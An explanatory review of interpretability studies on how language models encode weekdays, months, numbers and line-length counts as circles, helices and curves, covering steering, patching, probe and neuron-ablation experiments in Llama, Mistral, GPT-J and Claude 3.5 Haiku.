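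They steered at the weekday token in layer 2, moving around the loop at constant speed, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The output changed in steps, staying almost the same near each day and changing quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response, in line with what Wurgaft and colleagues had seen.

Their explanation is that so close to the output, the remaining layers turn a change in the activation fairly directly into a change in probabilities, so blending two days yields a blend of two answers. From layer 2, there are many layers left to amplify some differences and suppress others. The steps did in fact grow sharper the further through the network they measured. They appeared with the calendar questions too, when Gupta and colleagues steered at the weekday token in layer 2. (That comparison changes two things at once, since the smooth result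 comes from a later token as well as a later layer. It could hardly be otherwise, because in layer 2 the model hasn't yet put the answer at the later token.)

Steps suggest separate states because of how language models respond to small changes in their activations. Earlier studies found that activations produced by real text tend to sit in regions, called activation plateaus, where a small change has little effect on the model's later computation. Activations that text doesn't produce are more sensitive. Sensitivity can therefore serve as a rough test of whether an activation resembles those that real text produces.

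Gupta and colleagues mapped it over the whole disc around the weekday centre. At each point they computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the layer-28 activation changes per unit change in each number at layer 2. They then took the table's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The map had seven minima, one at each day. These stretched inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, hence the paper's title.

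The size of the effect depends on the measure. On the ring in Llama, the overall norm was only 12 percent higher between the days than at them. The difference was 30 percent in Mistral 7B and 1 percent in GPT-2 XL. The contrast is large only for pushes along the ring, where activations between the days were 3.7 times as sensitive as those at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. So the evidence for plateaus is good in Llama and Mistral but weak in GPT-2 XL.

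To check whether the steps merely reflect the seven weekday words in the vocabulary, Gupta and colleagues removed those words from the output before measuring how it changed. The effect shrank a good deal, but the seven peaks remained, and the words that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely had nothing to do with weekdays.

The ring could still be continuous, because later layers might round a continuous value to the nearest day, much as a program might keep an exact time and print only the date. Steps in the output would then be little evidence about layer 2. Settling this requires finding out whether anything puts activations between the days.

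### Clock times

Time of day is the obvious candidate, and Gupta and colleagues could build on the "very early" and "very late" test to study it. They used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and examined the activation at the weekday token.

If the ring worked like the dial of a weekly clock, each day would span about 51 degrees and each hour would turn the activation by roughly 2 degrees. Midnight would then lie about 26 degrees from noon, the middle of the day. The largest measured shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts went in the expected direction, with early hours leaning towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

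The model does represent the hour at that token, but 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. The main axis for clock time was at 88 degrees to that plane, nearly a right angle.

They then intervened on the model's activations. Given "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model predicts an hour. If position on the ring stood for time, moving the activation at "Wednesday" halfway towards Thursday should shift the prediction by roughly 12 hours. It shifted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, and a random push of the same size had no larger effect. When they instead pushed along the difference between late and early sentences, leaving out the part that runs along the ring, the prediction moved 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction.

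This is the paper's most convincing result because it leaves the least room for another explanation. A push of the same kind and size at the same token changes the hour when it follows the clock-time direction but not when it follows the ring. The small shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are real, but the model doesn't appear to read the time from them.

### Doubt between two days

Points between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. The smooth blending of probabilities in layer 28 would fit that idea well. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Each sentence paired days that were one, two or three days apart, and the wording varied in five steps from complete confidence in one day to complete confidence in the other.

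As the wording became less certain, the activations moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days. If doubt were an intermediate position on the ring, they should have travelled around the arc instead. At an even split they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. For days two apart, for example, the average distance fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. As the wording began to favour the other day, most activations (76 to 95 percent) lined up with that day's spoke and moved outwards again. Five other sets of phrases, including explicit odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

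This test is weaker than the one with clock times. The activations lay about a fifth of a day's spacing from the nearest spoke, whether the sentence was certain or not. Angles scattered at random around the ring would lie an average of a quarter of a day's spacing from the nearest of the seven spokes, so the alignment isn't tight. The argument depends more on the points forming two distinct groups, but the groups separate cleanly only for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, which matter most for the idea of a continuous ring, the two spokes are too close together to tell whether the points form two groups.

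Wurgaft and colleagues found something similar. They made Llama 3.1 70B less sure of its answers by asking it to add larger numbers of days, up to 20, and averaged the activations separately for each range of numbers. The averages formed a series of rings, stacked into something like a bent cylinder. Steering around the first three rings still took the model through the days in order, with its answers more spread out on each successive ring. The two papers used different models and prompts. Their results differ on whether uncertainty runs inwards or along the axis of a cylinder, but in both cases it doesn't run around the ring.

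### Weekdays in ordinary text

Something nobody has thought to test for might fill the gaps. So Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a weekday. They used about a third of them to find the plane of the circle and looked at where the other 32,799 fell.

Activations at first seemed to fill the gaps between days on the ring. Those for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii around their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. But the preceding text might add to this scatter by shifting all seven days together, without changing their positions relative to one another. To check for this, the researchers replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven activations with the same preceding text, and subtracted the average of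 the seven from each.

Subtracting the common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and left the activations in seven separate clusters. Subtracting an average doesn't remove a rotation, so if words such as "late at night" had rotated the whole circle, the clusters would have smeared into one another. The context mostly moved the circle and changed its size, while each day kept its angle.

That makes it unlikely that a common property of text places weekdays between the clusters, at least within a 16-token excerpt, though it doesn't rule out a rare one. It also shows that a plot could easily mislead in either direction, since the same data look like a filled disc or seven separate clusters depending on whether one removes the effect of context.

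Gupta and colleagues note that nobody fully understands what causes activation plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations that real text produces. The higher sensitivity between the days might also depend on their choice of a spline, though they reply that people who interpret such curves face the same problem. They also studied only one concept, whose values are already discrete. Josh Engels, Eric Michaud and Thomas Fel, who co-wrote some of the work under discussion, commented on a draft, but that doesn't mean they accept its conclusions.

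### What seven points do for a shorter description

The circle shortens the description even if nothing lies on the arcs between the days. In Llama 3.1 8B, each direction takes 4,096 numbers, so a separate direction for each of the seven days takes 28,672. Two directions that span the circle's plane take 8,192, plus a handful of numbers for the positions of the days. A full description would also have to include what the plane leaves out, because seven averages can differ in up to six dimensions.

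Treating the days as separate points gives up the continuous coordinate. Identifying which of seven days an activation represents takes about 2.8 bits, while giving its angle to the nearest degree takes about 8.5. If the model does not use the positions between days, the additional 5.7 bits describe noise or the effects of context, and reporting that an activation is "40 percent of the way from Monday to Tuesday" adds no information about the day.

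The spokes also bring the geometric account closer to the one based on dictionary features, because a spoke, like a dictionary feature, is a fixed direction with a variable strength. However, Gupta and colleagues measure their spokes from the centre of the ring, which may not be the zero point that an autoencoder uses. The shortest description of weekdays may therefore be a list of seven such features and their angles, without a curve.

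This doesn't necessarily apply to every curve. The mean of a bell curve can take intermediate values, and the model's outputs change with them. A list of separate features would need another entry for each additional value to be distinguished, while the curve covers them all. But Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer, where the weekdays also look smooth. If steering along their curve from an early layer still changed the output gradually, that would show the kind of continuity that the weekdays seem to lack.

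## Whether the model does calendar arithmetic on the circle

A circle of months would make calendar arithmetic easy even if nothing lies between the months. If January is at 30 degrees, February at 60 and so on, then August is at 240. Adding six months is a turn of 180 degrees, which gives 420 degrees. This is the same as 60 degrees, or February.

Researchers came to expect such a rotation from work on small transformers in 2022 and 2023. Several groups found that networks that learned the general rule of modular addition placed the numbers on circles. Some of these networks used an algorithm now called the Clock, which combines the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, as in the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Other networks learned a variant called the Pizza, which also uses circles.

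### Moving the starting day

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do calendar arithmetic on the circle, using prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They paired each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days, which gave 49 weekday prompts, and each of the twelve months with durations of one to twelve months, which gave 144 month prompts. Llama answered 143 of the month prompts correctly but only 29 of the weekday prompts, and Mistral answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles but did no better than guessing on either task, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

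They then changed the starting day inside the model. At the token for the day, they took the top five principal components and trained a linear probe to find a plane in which the days formed a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. Averaging removes any other record of the starting day from that activation. If the answer still changes to fit the new day, the position on the circle must be enough to change it.

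Across 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions, this worked almost as well in the early layers as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. The effect was clearest for weekdays. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities) averaged 2.58 higher than the old one's, or odds of about 13 to 1. With the plane found by a sparse autoencoder, the gap was 2.01. That plane also worked better at other layers. At layer 6, it gave a gap of 2.32, while the layer-8 probe had no effect.

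In a further test they tried 100 angles at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. These results are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add two days by rotating around it. A model that read "Monday" from the circle, converted it to a number and added 2 would respond to the intervention in the same way.

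Engels and colleagues suspected a rotation. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they subtracted everything that the starting day and the duration could explain separately. In layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a clear circle of answers. They suggested that late MLP layers might produce this circle with something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm, but they didn't test this.

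### Where the month meets the number

Feucht and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B does the calculation. They asked it "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When the offset was at most one full cycle, the model got 82 percent of the months right, 92 percent of the weekdays and 97 percent of the hours.

With January counted as 1, the model correctly answered all 66 month questions in which the month number and the offset add up to 12 or less. On the other 78 questions with offsets up to twelve, where the count has to pass December, its accuracy works out to 67 percent. Passing December is no harder than any other step on a circle, so the errors look more like those of a calculation on a line that starts in January.

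To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. It looks for a small set of directions that carry one variable, such as the starting month:

1. Take two prompts, say "two months after April" and "six months after October".
2. While the model processes the first prompt, replace the part of its activation that lies along the chosen directions with the corresponding part from the second.
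3. If those directions carry the starting month and nothing else, the model should now answer "December", two months after October.
4. Adjust the directions, leaving the model itself alone, until this works as often as possible on 3,584 pairs of prompts. Then test them on 512 new pairs.

They ran the search separately for the starting point, the offset and the answer, at every layer of the last token. Just before the MLP of layer 18, eight directions were enough to swap the starting month in 93 percent of test pairs, and eight were enough to swap the offset in 98 percent. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer now worked in 85 percent of pairs. Weekdays and hours followed the same pattern. So the model brings the offset to the last token by about layer 15 and the starting point by about layer 18,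 and the layer 18 MLP combines them.

At the last token, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had begun to appear. This suggests, though not strongly, that the model doesn't calculate with such a circle. They searched only the top five principal components, and Engels and colleagues had found that a plain PCA plot could miss the circle of answers because the inputs interfered with it. Patching between different tasks gives better evidence.

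### Fourteen months

If the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 before answering February, its activation should contain a representation of 14 that also works in other prompts. Feucht and colleagues inserted the relevant part of the activation for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model tended to answer 14. Across all month questions, it gave the expected sum more than 60 percent of the time and never named a month.

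Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers in this experiment, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. For prompts like "twenty months after October", which the model answered incorrectly, patching still revealed the correct sum (30 in this case) 63 percent of the time. Many of the mistakes therefore seem to happen when the model converts a large sum into a month.

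The reverse experiment also worked. When the researchers inserted the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Transfers from addition succeeded at least 40 percent of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

The resulting number was sometimes exactly 100 too large, so that August plus six gave 114. Feucht and colleagues think this may happen because calendar questions don't require a hundreds digit. For weekdays, patching worked if Monday counted as 5, but a later steering experiment worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

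### The number helix

The model also represents the numbers it adds on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave GPT-J the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in its activations. The strongest repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Among the numbers up to 99, the activations also moved steadily along one direction as the number grew. They combined these patterns, together with one that repeats every 100 numbers, into a single formula:

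helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The brackets contain nine values, one for the line and a sine and cosine pair, called a Fourier feature, for each of the four periods. The matrix C maps these values into activation space. With only one period, the curve would be an ordinary helix. The period-10 pair puts all numbers with the same last digit at the same point on its circle, and the period-2 pair separates odd numbers from even ones.

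The test of whether the model uses this shape started with a sum that the model had got right and changed its first number. It then replaced the activation at that number with the one the formula gives for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table gives the result at the best layer.

| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
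|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of the actual activation. The circles without the line do nearly as well, at 6.83, so the line contributes little. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no such effect, so the result can't be explained by a nine-term formula being flexible enough to fit anything. For multiplication and division, nine principal components do better than the helix, so the model must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

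Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J adds. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, although they couldn't isolate the step in which the model combines the two angles. They also found signs of the helix of the sum in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it influenced the answer less in Llama.

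### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues supply part of the missing step for Llama. They trained linear probes on ordinary addition problems to read the sine and cosine of the answer for every period up to 150, and picked out periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the unreduced sums again lay on circles with base-10 periods, even though the natural periods are 12, 7 and 24.

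They then looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write to the directions carrying the sum, and found 28, about 0.2 percent of the total. Sixteen of these also write strongly to the corresponding directions for months, and fifteen to those for weekdays. The researchers set different groups of neurons to zero and measured the model's accuracy in percent, using calendar offsets of at most one cycle.

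| Task | All neurons | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of their layer's contribution to all four tasks. But without them the model still answers the calendar questions far better than chance, so it must have other ways to reach the answer.

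Each neuron has a period. It takes two weighted sums of the incoming activation, passes one through a smooth threshold, multiplies the two, and writes the product along a fixed direction. Multiplying is useful because cos(a + b) expands into products of sines and cosines of a and b. In one period-5 neuron, for example, the first weighted sum is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. By Feucht and colleagues' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons respond to the starting hour in one sum and the offset in the other on the hours task. None do so in plain addition, where both sums respond to both numbers. Together, the neurons with a given period write a vector that points roughly to the correct angle on that period's circle.

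For "six months after August", the last token has received the offset, 6, and August, as the number 8, by layer 18. The MLP then adds the two numbers on each circle separately.

| Period | Six | August | Sum | Angle of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 288° |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 144° |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 252° |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 101° |

The first three rows are the same for 4, 14, 24 and 34. Period 20 narrows these to 14 and 34, and period 50 separates those two. Later layers convert 14 into February, and a circle of months appears at the last token. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how this conversion works.

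The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. A position on a circle of period 50 is enough to identify any number below 50, but neighbouring numbers lie close together on a circle that large, whereas they are at opposite ends of the period-2 circle. When the researchers set only the two parity neurons to zero, some of the probability moved from the correct month to the months on either side of it.

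### How firm the evidence is

Feucht and colleagues also rotated the activation on all the relevant circles to the angles for a different sum. Setting the sum to 6, for example, should make the model answer "June" whatever the question was. On average it did, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size, which takes the activation well outside its normal range. The intervention also failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the paper, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote.

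*Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026) reports an unreviewed replication by an independent researcher. The probes and the steering both worked again. Steering at a strength of 5 produced the intended month 79 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent at the original strength of 10.

Yudin also removed the twelve probe directions (a sine and a cosine for each of six periods) from layer 18. Accuracy fell only from 66 to 62 percent on months and from 92 to 86 percent on addition. New probes trained on what was left found similar circles, and removing them all took about 36 dimensions. This could be consistent with the result for the 28 neurons, because most of a neuron's output may lie outside the twelve directions. But in another of Yudin's experiments, removing twelve freshly trained directions from the same layer cut weekday accuracy by more than 40 points, and the post doesn't explain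 the difference. Even removing such directions from all of layers 15 to 22 left accuracy on months at 44 percent. The circles are clearly involved, but they are probably not the only way the model represents the sum.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies what happens when a model adds several numbers and has to carry. It describes a shape anchored by digits, along which a continuous carry value shifts the activation, and it attributes errors to noise that pushes this value across a threshold. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered only sums of two numbers below 100, so their helix was not meant to cover carrying over several numbers.

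### Do the two calendar studies conflict?

The two studies mostly looked at different stages. Engels and colleagues intervened on the word for the day or month, before the model had copied it to the last token in layers 15 to 17. Feucht and colleagues studied what happens at the last token after that. The model could well represent the starting month on the circle and then do the addition in another form.

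The step between them would have to convert the month circle to base-10 circles, which a linear map can't do. A linear map can only stretch the month circle into an ellipse, on which neighbouring months stay neighbours, but the parity circle has to put August and September at opposite ends. Some earlier MLP would have to do the conversion. This fits the patching results of Engels and colleagues, who found that MLPs at the day or month token matter before attention copies the information onward.

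The studies disagree about the rotation that Engels and colleagues suspected in the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle of answers seems to be a result of the calculation rather than the means of doing it. But Engels and colleagues based their suggestion on Mistral 7B, and nobody has repeated the patching between months and ordinary sums in that model.

The errors also differ between the models. In the earlier study, Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 month questions right, so it made at most one error on questions that pass December. In the published results for Mistral, the model missed 6 of the 66 questions that stay within the year and 13 of the 78 that don't, a much smaller difference than in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts and scoring also differed, so these figures don't show that the other models rotate. But because the errors vary this much, Llama-3.1-8B's errors on questions that pass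 December are weak evidence for a general rule about language models.

A direct test would be to move Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the word "August" along the month circle to September, and check whether the sum at layer 18 changes from 14 to 15. If it did, the month circle would be the source of the number, but the addition would still happen elsewhere.

### What a shared adder saves

In a description of Llama-3.1-8B, one addition mechanism replaces separate rotations around a circle for months, weekdays and hours, as well as another method for adding numbers. Using one mechanism for all four tasks shortens the description more than any of the calendar circles could.

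The helix also shortens the description of the numbers. In GPT-J, giving each number from 0 to 99 its own direction would take 100 vectors of 4,096 entries, while the helix needs nine. Using nine principal components also takes nine vectors, but it requires a table of nine coordinates for each of the 100 numbers as well. The helix's coordinates come from a formula, and for addition the helix also preserves more of what the model uses. For multiplying by 1.5, however, the table would be worth the extra length.

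The calendar tasks also need rules for turning names into numbers and sums back into names. These rules add to the length of the description, but nobody has yet worked out what they are, and even the numbering of weekdays is uncertain. Without the rules, the account predicts that the model computes 30 for "twenty months after October", but not the wrong month it then gives.

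## Counting characters on a curve: how a model decides where to break a line

Researchers have traced the addition in month arithmetic but not the steps before and after it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a more complete account of line breaking. They followed the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the lengths of individual tokens to the prediction of a newline, and found that the numerical steps consist of building curves, rotating them and adding them.

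### The task

Source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and language models train on a lot of this text. To predict it well, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would run past the limit. But the model receives text as a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. So it must learn the length of every token, add up the lengths since the last newline, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it hasn't written yet. Small models learn this too. When earlier researchers sorted the skills of a model with 70 million parameters into clusters, predicting newlines in fixed-width text was one of the 400 largest clusters.

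Gurnee and colleagues built their dataset by removing all the newlines from varied prose and inserting new ones at the last word boundary before a fixed limit. The limits ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every limit, and by the third line it gave newlines a high probability in the right places.

Gurnee and colleagues use a running example, a prompt about chemical elements with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. The third begins "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long, and the next word should be "aluminum". That word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight are left, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits.

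(The prompt never states the limit. Each break shows that the line so far did fit and that the next word would not have. Here that only places the limit between 49 and 52, and at 52 "aluminum." would just fit. The model gave the newline a probability of 0.79.)

### Four descriptions of the count

Gurnee and colleagues found the first clues in the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for several layers. The dictionary had 10 million entries. Two features were active on the word "called". One responds when the line has about 35 to 55 characters so far, and the other when it has about 45 to 65. To find more, they averaged every feature's activation at each character count and looked for smooth curves that changed a lot with the count. Ten features qualified. Their ranges overlap and get wider as the count grows, much as people and animals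 judge large numbers less precisely than small ones. The researchers compare these features to place cells in the brains of mice, each of which fires when the animal is at a particular spot.

A second description uses a flat subspace. The team averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 mean vectors. Six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance among these vectors.

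The means form a curve in this six-dimensional subspace. It looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the other three. Projecting an activation into the subspace and finding the nearest point on the curve gives an estimate of the count. The length of the projection indicates the level of confidence in the estimate. The ten features rebuild the curve well because two or three neighbouring features are active at a time and their strengths interpolate between them. The rebuilt curve has slight kinks near the features' directions.

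The last description uses 150 logistic probes, one for each count, whose outputs form a probability distribution over counts. After layer 1, their typical error is about five characters. Each probe's response is strongest near its own count, weakens further away, then rises slightly again. These smaller rises, called ripples, appear when a curve has to keep many points apart in few dimensions.

The character count is a better candidate for a continuous scale than the days of the week. It takes only whole-number values, but if the probes can't reliably distinguish 42 from 45, they show no gaps between neighbouring values like the one between Monday and Tuesday.

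A single linear probe on the same layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. As with the weekdays, a good score doesn't show that the values lie along a straight line. A probe scores well whenever the count rises steadily in some direction, as it does along the axis of a helix. Even with this score, the typical error is about five characters for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, which is enough to put a line break in the wrong place.

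### Why one dimension is too few

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model would not keep the count on a line. One is that a line gives poor resolution. Spacing neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish them despite noise would make the vector for 150 much longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so mostly a vector's direction matters. Seen from the zero point, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees, which leaves an average of 1.2 degrees for each of 150 counts. A curve that winds through several dimensions can be much longer without its points getting further from zero.

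The other reason is that attention heads have to compare the count with the line width. An attention head uses one linear map to compute a query from the current token, and another to compute a key from each earlier token. It scores each earlier token by the dot product of the query and that token's key, and attends mostly to the tokens with the highest scores. It then copies a linear function of those tokens to the current position.

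Suppose the model stored the count i and the width k as plain numbers. The score would then be proportional to i × k. For a count of 42 and a width of 50 this is 2,100, but for a count of 20 and a width of 150 it is 3,000, although that line has 130 characters to go. (If the model also had a constant to work with, a head could compute i − k, but the constant needs a second dimension. The score would also keep rising as the line filled up, when the aim is a peak at a chosen distance from the end.)

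Now suppose that both numbers lie on circles, with each character worth a turn of α degrees. A head can rotate the count by a few characters, say ε, before comparing it with the width. The dot product is then

cos α(i + ε − k),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. With 150 characters to a full turn and ε = 5, however, the score with eight characters left is still 99 percent of the maximum. More dimensions allow the curve to bend more tightly, which makes the peak narrower. So a plane is enough to make the comparison possible, and the other dimensions make it precise.

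### From token lengths to a curve

The model's token vectors already encode token length before the first layer. The average vectors for lengths of 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle, with a third component that rises and falls around it. These three components account for 70 percent of the variance.

Five attention heads in layer 0 turn the token lengths into a first estimate of the count. Each head attends only to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum number. One head, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight tokens. A token has about four characters on average, so full attention on the newline corresponds to a count of around 4 × 4 = 16. If the head no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must be at least 12 tokens long, which corresponds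 to about 48 characters. The head adds a correction when the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

Each head therefore makes only a rough classification, and its output varies almost along a straight line. But the heads switch over at different points in the line of text, so the sum of their outputs follows a curve. A single head can't add curvature that its inputs don't have, because it can only take weighted averages of them and apply a linear map.

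The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six heads from layer 1 raises the R² to 0.97. The layer 1 heads work similarly, but they can use the estimate from layer 0 as well as the token lengths, so their own outputs are already curved. The probes' responses get narrower with each layer from 0 to 3, as one would expect if the model keeps refining its estimate.

At newline tokens, the model represents a different number, the width of the line that just ended. It seems to calculate this similarly, by counting the characters between one newline and the next, but with a partly different set of heads.

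### Comparing the count with the width

The line width lies on its own curve in the residual stream. To see how the model compares the two curves, Gurnee and colleagues studied what they call a boundary head, an attention head that activates features for an approaching line end. They passed the 150 count probes through the head's query map and 150 similar probes for the width through its key map. Afterwards, each count was most similar to a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost as long as the previous one. The researchers compare the features the head activates to brain cells that fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

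The head responds to the difference between the two numbers, so it works for any line width. It also works with other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars. The ripples make some counts and widths look similar when they are far apart, but attention largely suppresses this because a head gives most of its weight to the highest scores.

A linear map can slide only some curves along themselves in this way, and usually can't do it with a tightly wound one. It works for the count curve because that curve is close to a combination of sines and cosines, in which shifting the count is a rotation. Fourier features explain at most 10 percent less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as any set of that size can.

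Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, and several layers contain such a set. In the set that the team studied most closely, each head has a different offset. With the first head alone, the model couldn't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, because the head's output is about the same for both. That head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, the second head's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output varies almost along a line, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced. (The two dimensions hold 92 percent of the variance.)

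The researchers first found one boundary head and predicted that there were others, because a single head could not have produced the curve they saw. They then found the others, which is good evidence for the geometric account because it shows that the account can do more than describe existing measurements.

### Whether the next word fits

At about 90 percent of the model's depth, the activations contain both the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word. The team averaged the activations for each value from 1 to 15 and found that the two quantities lie on only moderately bent curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

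We can see why that helps by treating both curves as straight. If i characters remain and the next word needs j, the activation contains i·u + j·v, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. Its dot product with v − u is j − i. The word fits if this is zero or less, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. If u and v were the same direction, the activation would hold only the sum i + j, which is the same for a ten-character word with eight characters left as for an eight-character word with ten left.

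The two versions of the chemical prompt come out as follows.

| | "aluminum." | "tin." |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | 50 | 50 |
| Characters so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining (i) | 8 | 8 |
| Characters needed, with the space (j) | 10 | 5 |
| j − i | 2 | −3 |
| Correct prediction | newline | "tin" |

In the first case the word is only two characters too long, which is less than the typical error of the probes after layer 1. To detect such a small difference, the model needs the later refinements of the count and the combined resolution of the boundary heads.

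Gurnee and colleagues found a flat boundary from the averages and used it to classify real tokens. It reached an AUC of 0.91, which means that if you pick at random one token that should be followed by a newline and one that shouldn't, the boundary ranks the two correctly 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors come from describing the decision with only three dimensions, and others from Haiku's predictions of the next word. The researchers also used the length of the word that actually came next, which isn't always the one Haiku predicted.

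Dictionary features show the same decision. Some activate when the likely next word is too long to fit on the line, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others activate when the word just fits, and they lower that probability.

### Tests of the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the count by setting the main components of the mean vectors to zero in one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing the plane that holds the number of characters remaining had the same effect.

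They also changed the model's representation of the character count in the chemical prompt. In three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the mean vector for the true count and added the mean vector for another. They did this at both the last token and the one before it to keep them consistent. With a limit of 50, "aluminum." fits if the count is 40 or less. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation changed whether the model broke the line. A similar intervention on the number of characters remaining also worked.

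The ablations cover many texts, while the patching results come from a single prompt. Together they are strong evidence that the model uses the information in these subspaces, but they don't favour the curve over the ten features, because both describe the same activations. The argument for the curve comes from the boundary heads, where one rotation describes what would otherwise take a large table of interactions between features.

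The heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. In git diffs, which list changes to files, "@@" marks a place where the line count may have to restart. So in another test, the team inserted "@@" into the chemical prompt, where it has no meaning, and kept the line length the same. The heads attended partly to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline as it had before.

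As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions, half of them a single character repeated. Most strings moderately lowered the probability of a newline, but it usually remained the top prediction. A few had a large effect, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||". Most of these are used in code or to separate pieces of text. The strings that drew the most attention away from the newline also tended to disrupt the prediction most, but this is a correlation, and some strings could interfere in other ways too.

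The effect also appears in direct questions about which of two texts is shorter. When one text contains "@@", the model tends to compare only the part after it with the other text, and picks the other text as shorter if that part is longer. Swapping the order of the options doesn't change this.

### What the study leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit. It might use the longest line in the document, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. They also didn't study how it handles changes in line width within a document, uncertainty in its character count, or special cases such as links and footnote commands, whose characters may not appear on the page.

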